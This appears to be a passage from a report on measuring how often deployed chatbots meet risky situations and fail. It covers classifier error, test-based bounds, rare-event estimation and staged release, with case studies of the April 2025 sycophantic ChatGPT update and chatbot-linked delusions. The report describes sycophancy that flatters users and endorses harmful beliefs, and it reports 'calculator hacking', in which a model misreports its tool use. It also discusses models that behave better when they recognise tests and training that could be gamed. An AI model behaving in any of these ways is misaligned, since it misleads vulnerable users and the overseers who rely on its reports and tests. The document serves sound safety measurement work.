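|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Conversations or tasks | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Messages from users | 100 | 6,000 | 200 |
| Hours | 3 | 150 | 50 |
| Agent actions | 0 | 0 | 40,000 |

The dose questions are the most common hazard when counted by users, the agent when counted by conversations or tasks, and dependence when counted by messages. A company that reported only shares of messages would hardly notice the dose questions.

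It makes sense to count exposure in whichever unit gives the harm one more chance to happen. For a wrong dose, that unit is the question a user asks, and for a deleted file, it is the action the model takes. For dependence, it is probably the person, observed over months, because no single message causes the harm. Since these units differ, a company can compare hazards only after converting each to a common measure, such as the number of people seriously harmed in a year.

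The best-known figures on this subject, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), depend on whether users or messages are counted. In October 2025, the company estimated the percentages of users and messages that showed possible signs of a mental health emergency or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The table converts these percentages into numbers, assuming 800 million weekly users, a figure that Sharma and colleagues cite from the same month, and 2.5 billion messages a day, United Nations University's figure for mid-2025.

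| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Users a week | Share of messages | Messages a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 1.25 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 250,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 750,000 |

Suicidal planning and emotional attachment are equally common among users. Signs of suicide risk appear in many more messages than signs of emotional attachment do, partly because OpenAI used a broader definition of suicide risk for messages. It counted only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent when measuring users, but also included implicit signs and suicidal thoughts when measuring messages. The categories overlap, since one person can show several signs. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change significantly as its methods and users changed, and they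 are now more than a year old.

The figures also show that the exposure classes for cars would fit chatbots badly, because exposure varies so much between users. With 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, the average user sent about 25 messages a week, or 1,300 a year. At a rate of 0.05%, that user would send a message with signs of suicidal thinking less than once a year. A carmaker would put a situation that rare in E1, the lowest class that can still lead to an ASIL. But most users never send such a message and a few send many, and for a person in crisis who talks to the chatbot every day, the exposure is E4.

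Hours of use are a natural measure of exposure for cars, and they can be informative for AI models too. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. But a faster model does more in an hour. Anthropic has offered a mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast as usual, so an hour in that mode could contain 2.5 times as many chances for an error.

An agent's individual actions are easier to count, but counting them can make a hazard look small. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (individual actions such as running a program or sending an email) from business customers and others who connect their own software to its models. About 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions to finish a task would take 1.6 irreversible ones on average. If those were spread randomly across tasks, about 80%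 of tasks would include at least one.

About 73% of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats that as an upper limit because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

### From a sample to an estimate

A company can estimate exposure by sampling its traffic, classifying the sample while protecting people's privacy, correcting for the classifier's mistakes, and scaling the result up to all its users.

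Sampling is the easiest step, though the unit matters here too. A random sample of messages gives more weight to heavy users than a random sample of people does. Similarly, Anthropic's sample of tool calls overrepresents agents that take many small steps, such as those that edit files repeatedly. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the study by Chatterji and colleagues used 1.58 million messages drawn at random from over 1.1 million conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes it as an analysis of 1.5 million conversations, which seems to confuse messages with conversations.

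Large samples leave little random error. If a hazard is present in 0.05% of messages, a sample of 100,000 will contain about 50 cases, give or take 14. A sample of 1.5 million will contain about 750, give or take 54.

Another AI model usually does the classification, because millions of private messages are too many and too sensitive for people to read. In Clio, a model first summarises each conversation without private details. Clio then groups similar summaries and removes the small groups. A model describes the remaining groups, and another checks the descriptions for anything private. On 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reproduced the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Chatterji and colleagues also used models to classify messages. They combined the classifications with personal data only in a secure system that gave results for groups of at least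 100 users.

A score of 94% is good enough to show that coding is more popular than cooking, but it could be useless for measuring a rare hazard. Suppose a company runs a classifier on a million messages, of which 500, or 0.05%, contain the hazard. The classifier finds 90% of those, which is 450, and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,500 harmless messages, which is 9,995. It therefore flags 10,445 messages, or 1.04% of the sample. That is about 21 times the true share, and only about one in 23 flagged messages contains the hazard. If share of messages were treated as share of driving time, this error would also move the hazard from exposure class E2 to E3, which is enough to raise an ASIL by one grade.

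If the company knows the classifier's error rates, it can work backwards:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier finds, here 90%. The formula gives (1.0445% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.05%, which is correct. But the company must know the false-positive rate extremely accurately. If it believes the rate is 1% and the rate is really 1.05%, the formula gives 0.11%, more than twice the true value. If the rate is really 0.95%, the result is negative.

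It is better to have people check some of the flagged messages. If they read 1,000 and find 43 real cases, the classifier's precision is 4.3%, and

true share = flagged share × precision / recall

This again gives about 0.05%. By chance, the reviewers could easily have found 31 or 55 cases instead, so the estimate could have been anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.06%, which is still useful.

Recall is harder to check. The classifier missed 50 real cases among the roughly 990,000 messages it did not flag, so a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 of those messages to find one. The company can test the classifier on examples it writes itself, but the cases missed in practice may be unlike anything a tester would think of.

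False positives matter even more when a company counts users rather than messages. If a classifier wrongly flags one in 2,000 harmless messages, about 1.2% of people who send 25 harmless messages a week will have at least one flagged each week. That is eight times the 0.15% of users whom OpenAI reported as showing signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty in a footnote, comparing the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company doesn't give the classifier's error rates alongside its estimates, so outsiders can't tell how much errors affect the estimates.

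### How well the published classifiers work

Tamkin and colleagues looked for such mistakes by comparing Anthropic's safety classifiers with a second model's ratings of how worrying each conversation was. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, programmers with questions about security, and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They also missed real problems, flagging only 31% of a group of role-playing conversations with sensitive themes and no limits, which the second model had rated as worrying.

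A second classifier helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two classifiers each flagged 1% of harmless messages and their errors were unrelated, both would flag the same harmless message only about 100 times in a million. If both wrongly flagged the same messages about fantasy monsters, the second would add little.

Sharma and colleagues used two models in sequence. A small one discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, and a stronger one rated the severity of the remaining 110,233, about 7% of the total. On 50 conversations that a person also rated, the stronger model chose the same severity level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

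That is decent agreement, but the test was too small for so rare a hazard. Severe potential to distort reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. If the stronger model had wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 conversations as severe, those errors would have produced about 1,100 cases, nearly the whole estimate. A test on 50 conversations can't rule out a 1% error rate.

Missed cases would make the true number higher. In a separate test, the small model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the stronger one would have rated as moderate or severe. The researchers describe conversations in which, for example, the model confirmed that intelligence services were stalking someone. These descriptions are good evidence that the problem exists, but its frequency is much less certain than the sample size suggests, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

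Privacy makes this kind of checking difficult because reviewers can label only the conversations they are allowed to read. Sharma and colleagues drew their 50 conversations from those that users had submitted with a rating. People who submit ratings may have different conversations from everyone else, so a classifier's error rate on rated conversations may not hold for the rest.

Classifier errors can inflate the counts of common categories too. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later paper with almost the same name as the study by Chatterji and colleagues, covers users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. One author labelled 194 conversations by hand to test a classifier that sorts them into asking, doing and expressing. The classifier found 78% of the expressing conversations, but only 35% of those it labelled as expressing belonged in that category. So for every 100 conversations it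 labelled as expressing, the true number was about 45. The paper sensibly treats the classifier's figure as an upper limit.

### Scaling up

Sharma and colleagues apply the rates they found on Claude.ai to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a volume they consider conservative given ChatGPT's size. Each day, about 76,000 conversations would have severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

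These are numbers of conversations, not people. The 300,000 could come from 300,000 people with one conversation each or from 30,000 with ten. The study examined each conversation separately, so its results don't show which is the case, although the two call for different responses. The calculation also applies rates measured on one product to another product with a different model and mix of topics.

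And exposure is not yet harm. A company would still have to multiply it by how often the model fails in such situations.

### What the samples miss

Most of these studies cover people who use a chatbot on a company's own site or app. Clio's published results exclude business customers, including everyone who uses Anthropic's models through its API, the programming interface that lets other companies build the models into their own products. The ChatGPT study also covers only consumer plans, and excludes people under 18 and those who don't log in. If a pharmacy chain built a chatbot on one of these models and it gave customers wrong doses, none of the published figures would include those errors.

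Anthropic's study of agents covers the API, but only one action at a time, because the company has no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into one piece of work. It could not tell whether an agent's cryptocurrency trades really took place, and it believes many apparent thefts of data were security tests. Someone on the customer's side might also have reviewed an action that looked unsupervised to Anthropic.

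The customers themselves could often measure this better. A pharmacy's chatbot has a fairly fixed purpose, so the pharmacy could list the risky situations almost as a car engineer does, and it knows which requests belong to the same conversation. But this would measure the exposure of only one product, and somebody would have to add up the results from thousands of businesses to get the model's exposure.

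If anyone can download a model's weights, its developer may have no traffic to sample. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one copy might sit unused while another serves a million people through someone else's app.

Harm that occurs after a conversation is hard to detect, even on a company's own site. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users regretted sending a message the model wrote in 0.018%. They regard both figures as probable underestimates. Most of the people who had adopted false beliefs still held them, so they had no reason to complain. Those who regretted a message were counted only if they came back and said so.

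A patient who takes a wrong dose suggested by a chatbot and ends up in hospital has little reason to tell the chatbot. The hospital knows about the overdose but will not connect it with an AI model unless a doctor asks where the patient got the dosage.

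## Estimating failures at full deployment from tests before release

A company that knows how often risky situations arise must still use tests before release to estimate the failure per demand, which is how likely the model is to respond badly in one of those situations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in wide use answer billions a day. A model can therefore pass every test and still fail thousands of times in its first week.

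### The rule of three

Suppose a model passes all of n independent tests. If its true probability of failing each one is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. A model that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all, but a model with a failure rate of 1 in 20,000 would have had a 61% chance of doing so. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 tests without a failure.

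If some tests fail, the same reasoning gives a higher bound. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems that learn by trial and error, uses the general version, the Clopper–Pearson bound. This is the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing as few failures as the tests found. One failure in n tests gives a bound of about 4.7/n, and two give about 6.3/n. If no tests fail, the lower bound is zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so the result doesn't show whether the model never fails or fails rarely.

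The rule assumes that the tests are independent and that the grading detects every failure. If a company writes 100 versions of each of 100 questions, and the model always passes or fails all versions of a question together, the company has effectively run only 100 tests. The bound is then 3 in 100 instead of 3 in 10,000. If the tests are independent but the grading software detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000.

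### From a failure rate to a number of failures

The expected number of failures is a product of three numbers:

failures a week = messages a week × share that are demands × failure per demand

Figures exist for the first two terms in the case of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts. Silicon Canals' *By July 2025 ChatGPT had reached roughly 10% of the world’s adults* reports that ChatGPT users sent around 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. If 0.05% of them showed such signs, as OpenAI estimated that October, there were about 9 million demands a week. The failure rates in the table are illustrations, not measurements of ChatGPT.

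| Failure per demand | Failures a week | Failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900,000 | 47 million |
| 3 in 10,000 | 2,700 | 140,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 4,700 |

A developer would be pleased with 10,000 clean tests on suicidal messages, yet that result is compatible with 2,700 bad responses a week.

The message count is three months older than the 0.05% figure, and ChatGPT gained roughly 100 million weekly users in between. If each user sent as many messages as before, there were over 10 million demands a week by October instead of 9 million. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the failure rate, which varies by a factor of 10,000 in the table.

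The table counts bad responses, not injured people. One person may receive several bad responses in a long conversation, and some may do no lasting harm.

### Why scores on hard tests are not failure rates

Companies publish failure rates mostly for deliberately difficult tests. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as desired in 91% of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide. Applying the remaining 9% to 9 million demands a week would give 810,000 bad responses.

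Applying the test's error rates to all traffic would be a misuse of the score. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its test sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Nobody outside the company knows what percentage of real requests are that hard. If only 1% were, and the model handled all the others well, there would be 8,100 bad responses a week.

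Even the improvement from one model to the next may not carry over from tests to ordinary use. On hard conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, OpenAI's October update cut failures from 73% to 8%, an 89% reduction. OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in real traffic. For suicide and self-harm, the reductions were much closer, at 61% on the tests and an estimated 65% in real traffic.

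Tests can also be too easy. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The model may recommend a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. Single-message tests would miss this failure.

### Tests built from real traffic

A company that already has a popular model can test the next one on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. Another model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with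 each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same checks on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested this method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and lying about the use of tools. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

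The researchers looked separately at misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Across the GPT-5 releases they studied, they could compare simulation with OpenAI's usual hard prompts in 13 such cases. Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. Simulation was no better overall than assuming that the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor. That assumption was hard to beat because many rates had barely changed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large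 errors came from differences between the simulated software and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Using real conversations also helps when models can recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, 10,000 tests without a failure put an upper limit on its failure rate in tests, but not in deployment.

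Simulation is weakest at measuring rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. One in 2,000 messages is suicidal, so a model that mishandled one in 100 of those would be at that limit, and would give 90,000 bad responses a week at July 2025 traffic. A random sample of a million messages contains only about 500 suicidal ones, and even if the model handled all 500 well, its failure rate on such messages could still be as high as 0.6%.

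Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. A company could use a classifier to collect 10,000 suicidal messages instead of sampling 20 million messages at random to find that many. The test would then cover only the kinds of message that the classifier can find.

Outside researchers can't usually get a company's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still good enough for a rough outside check.

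### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the general problem of estimating a probability too small for random sampling. One of their solutions is importance sampling, which tests risky inputs more often than they occur in real use and gives each failure less weight to compensate:

weight = how often the input occurs in real use / how often it occurs in the test

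Suppose one kind of prompt makes up a millionth of real messages but a tenth of test prompts. Each test failure on that kind of prompt then counts as 1/100,000 of a failure when estimating the rate in real use. If the model fails on 20 of 1,000 test prompts, all of that kind, the estimated failure rate in real use is 1 in 5 million messages.

Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often very small language models would choose a particular next token (a word or part of one) after random text. They used about 4 billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling did best, ahead of a method that extrapolates from the model's internal activity without having to find an input that triggers the output.

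Importance sampling and extrapolation can both give poor estimates for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026) explain in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the output and then gives an estimate of zero. Extrapolation avoids this but tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone checking for catastrophic risks may prefer the overestimate, since an underestimate can hide a real danger.

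In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers from larger models. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collected its harmful answers, and weighted each by how likely the original model was to write it. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

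Another approach estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into more common steps. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those a longer answer, and so on for six steps, the longest answers have a probability of one in a million. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this idea to study extremely long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. They needed no access to the models' internals, so outsiders can use the method. They generated their prompts artificially, so the results are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but do not show how often real users get such answers.

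### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues forecast failures that have not yet appeared in any test by estimating how likely each prompt is to produce the bad behaviour. A prompt that a model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 passes almost every test, but it is much riskier than one the model always refuses.

They convert each prompt's probability p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then

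ln S = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts typically has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would then have about a 1 in 460 chance, the riskiest of 100,000 a 1 in 60 chance, and the riskiest of a million a 1 in 15 chance.

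To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, though the average error was a factor of about 50. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

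Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. Extrapolating from 10,000 tests on suicidal messages to a week's 9 million demands requires a factor of 900, just within that range. A year's demands require a factor of almost 50,000. Jones and colleagues think the line should extend that far, but they have not tested it.

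They also assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that even when this is true, the forecast can still be too low. If one kind of prompt is very risky but too rare to appear in the test, the forecast reflects only the other prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on toxic messages from WildChat, estimating the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. It underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested.

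Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the average squared error by a factor of about 60. But a model could learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. They checked for this and found no leaks, but their largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones.

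### Repeated tries and changed models

A persistent user can get a harmful answer from a model even if its failure rate per message is low. If each try independently has a 3 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, a person who tries 1,000 times has a 26% chance of getting at least one, and a person who tries 10,000 times has a 95% chance. Angell and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when it wrote only its most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

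For deliberate misuse, then, it makes more sense to estimate the chance of success per attacker than per message. The company can lower that chance without changing the model. If it blocks the attacker after 100 tries, the chance falls from 95% to 3%.

Test results also go out of date when the product changes. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. Changes in what users asked may explain part of this, but OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during those periods. A company that runs 10,000 tests without a failure on each of three versions can't count them as 30,000 tests of the latest version, because a change that fixes one failure may introduce another.

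### Staged release as a way to gather evidence

A company can also learn from real use by releasing a model to a small share of users first. The table assumes 9 million demands a week at full release and one week at each stage. The last column shows what would happen if the true failure rate were 3 in 10,000.

| Share of users | Demands in a week | Upper bound if no response fails | Expected failures at 3 in 10,000 |
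|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 3 |
| 1% | 90,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 27 |
| 10% | 900,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 270 |
| 100% | 9 million | 1 in 3 million | 2,700 |

If a model had passed 10,000 tests despite this failure rate, releasing it to 1% of users would almost certainly expose the problem within a week, after about 27 bad responses instead of 2,700. The company could then stop the release and correct the model. Releasing in stages also makes forecasting easier, because each stage is only ten times larger than the last. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method to live traffic to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk.

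The bounds in the table hold only if the company checks every demand. If it checks 10,000 of the 90,000 at the 1% stage and finds no failures, the bound is again 3 in 10,000. The first users also have to resemble the later ones. A random 1% of users gives better evidence than 1% made up of employees and enthusiasts, who may include few teenagers or people in crisis. A stage that lasts a week can't reveal harm that takes months to develop, such as growing dependence on the model.

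Engineers have had a similar debate about self-driving cars. Researchers at RAND calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would need about 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles required to demonstrate their safety through test driving alone. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Derek Jones (2025) called this silly, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could do it in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, the reliability researcher Jones was answering, maintained that strong claims of safety remain hard to prove from operation, and that how confident anyone can be afterwards depends heavily on how confident they could be before.

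Chatbots accumulate operating experience far faster than either fleet, but Strigini's point still applies. Staged release suits failures that a company can tolerate a few times while it learns. It is a poor way to find out whether a model will help someone make a pathogen, because the first failure could be catastrophic.

### Forecasting growth

A company planning a release also has to guess how much people will use the model. PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth* reports that weekly ChatGPT messages rose by more than 500% (more than sixfold) between July 2024 and July 2025. New users joined and existing ones sent more messages, so a forecast based only on user growth would have underestimated traffic. A company that expected traffic to double would have underestimated its failures by a factor of at least three, even if it knew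 the failure rate exactly.

If traffic grew sixfold and the model still failed in 3 of 10,000 demands, weekly failures would rise from 2,700 to 16,200. To keep them at 2,700, the company would have to reduce the failure rate to 1 in 20,000. Demonstrating that rate would take 60,000 tests without a failure instead of 10,000. Growth can also change the share of messages that are demands, because new users may want different things from the model.

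Traffic growth is still easier to deal with than the failure rate. A sixfold error in forecasting traffic is much smaller than the average error in the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, and the company can check its traffic every day and update its estimate of failures. It can also decide in advance how much traffic its evidence supports, and limit new accounts or messages per user until it has more evidence.

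## Harms from mass use of models below the capability thresholds

A model that stays below every capability threshold can still do a lot of harm if enough people use it. Small chances of harm add up over hundreds of millions of users, and a single fault can also affect all of them at the same time. An April 2025 update to ChatGPT carried both risks.

### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In one exchange, which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, ChatGPT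 wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness when someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and Sharma and colleagues later found a similar tendency in ratings on Claude.ai.

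The update passed OpenAI's review because almost every result looked good. Automated tests of the model's behaviour found no serious problem, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

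OpenAI does not mention the model's tier in its account. The update was almost certainly below the High threshold in all three areas of the Preparedness Framework, since flattery does not make a model better at biology, hacking or AI research. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the framework that month, but the old category might not have covered the update either, because it concerned a model's power to change people's minds and this model mostly told people they were right.

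A small trial could also easily miss a rare harm, such as a problem that affects one user in 100,000. Among 500 million users, that problem would affect 5,000 people.

A company that chooses between a warmer and a colder model after one day of testing can also overestimate how much people will like the warmer one in the long run. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had people talk to an AI every weekday for a month. In the first session, participants rated warmer versions, which tried to build a relationship with them, 11 points out of 100 more engaging than colder versions. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

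By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. If users sent as many messages each as they did on average that July, ChatGPT was answering about 1.8 billion a day and may have given several billion replies before the first correction.

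OpenAI then said that problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, could now block its release even when its test results were good. It added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some models before release, but it did not assign sycophancy a risk tier.

### Delusions, self-harm and dependence

The same year brought many reports of people whose delusions had grown during long conversations with chatbots. News stories often call this "AI psychosis", but *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, notes that the term is not an established diagnosis. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses the term "AI delusions" instead, because a delusion is a single symptom, while psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thought.

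Some of the best evidence that doctors are seeing such cases comes from Denmark. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse, most often by reinforcing delusions. The researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that might have helped, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

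The 38 patients are about 1 in 1,400 of the total, but this is a poor measure of how often chatbots do harm. Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so they must have missed cases. Some of the 38, though, might have become just as ill without a chatbot. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, thinks it found only a small fraction of the cases, but the researchers stress that the study does not prove causation.

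*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) studied 185 reports sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. About half came from the affected people and the rest from family, friends or partners. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Four reports, all from family, friends or partners, described a suicide. Only 6% of the affected people had a previous diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, although a third had some psychiatric diagnosis.

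People who write to a support group about harm from chatbots are not typical users. Their accounts were brief, and the clinicians agreed only moderately on which ones described delusions. Morrin and colleagues therefore treat the reports as an early warning, not as an estimate of how common the problem is.

Of the 86 reports that dated the start of the harm, most put it between April and September 2025. The researchers note that the sycophantic update and a new memory feature both appeared in April, but add that growing chatbot use alone might explain the timing. The sycophantic update was live for only a few days, so it is unlikely to have caused most of these cases by itself. The survey also opened in August 2025, which probably attracted people with recent problems.

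All of this evidence has the same weakness, which is that when a product has enough users, many of them will suffer serious harm whether or not the product is to blame. Suppose 900 million people use a chatbot every week and die by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, close to the world average. About 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many would have talked to it shortly before.

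If the chatbot raised or lowered the risk of suicide by 1%, the number of deaths would rise or fall by 900 a year. A collection of individual cases would look much the same either way. National statistics might also fail to show the difference, because the suicide rate varies from year to year for other reasons.

Families have sued AI companies after the deaths of young users. Kirk and colleagues connect these lawsuits with the concern that AI models keep users engaged at the expense of safety. The claims are still allegations. If a court upheld one, the ruling would establish what happened to one person, which is important for the family and for the company's liability, but it would not show how often such harm occurs.

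A company could learn more from a staged release if it randomly chose who got the new version first. If signs of crisis rose only among those people, the update would be the likely cause.

To study emotional dependence, Kirk and colleagues altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to make five versions, from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and encouraged a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for a month of short conversations. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. People who used the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were keener to seek AI companionship in future.

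Some participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 among those who also discussed emotional topics. If the ratio of one in 23 held for 100 million people, over 4 million more would show the pattern. This pattern is not a diagnosis of addiction, and the warmer versions had no measurable effect on participants' emotional or social health.

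Moderately warm versions produced the strongest attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was close to that level of warmth. So the effect does not depend on an extreme product designed to be a girlfriend.

Studies without random assignment are harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people who kept using social chatbots. Earlier use for companionship did not directly predict lower well-being later, but the study links the two indirectly, through reduced contact with other people. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that dependence on chatbots correlates with symptoms of mental illness. This could be because chatbots make people ill, or because ill and lonely people turn to chatbots.

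### Wrong answers in search and medical advice

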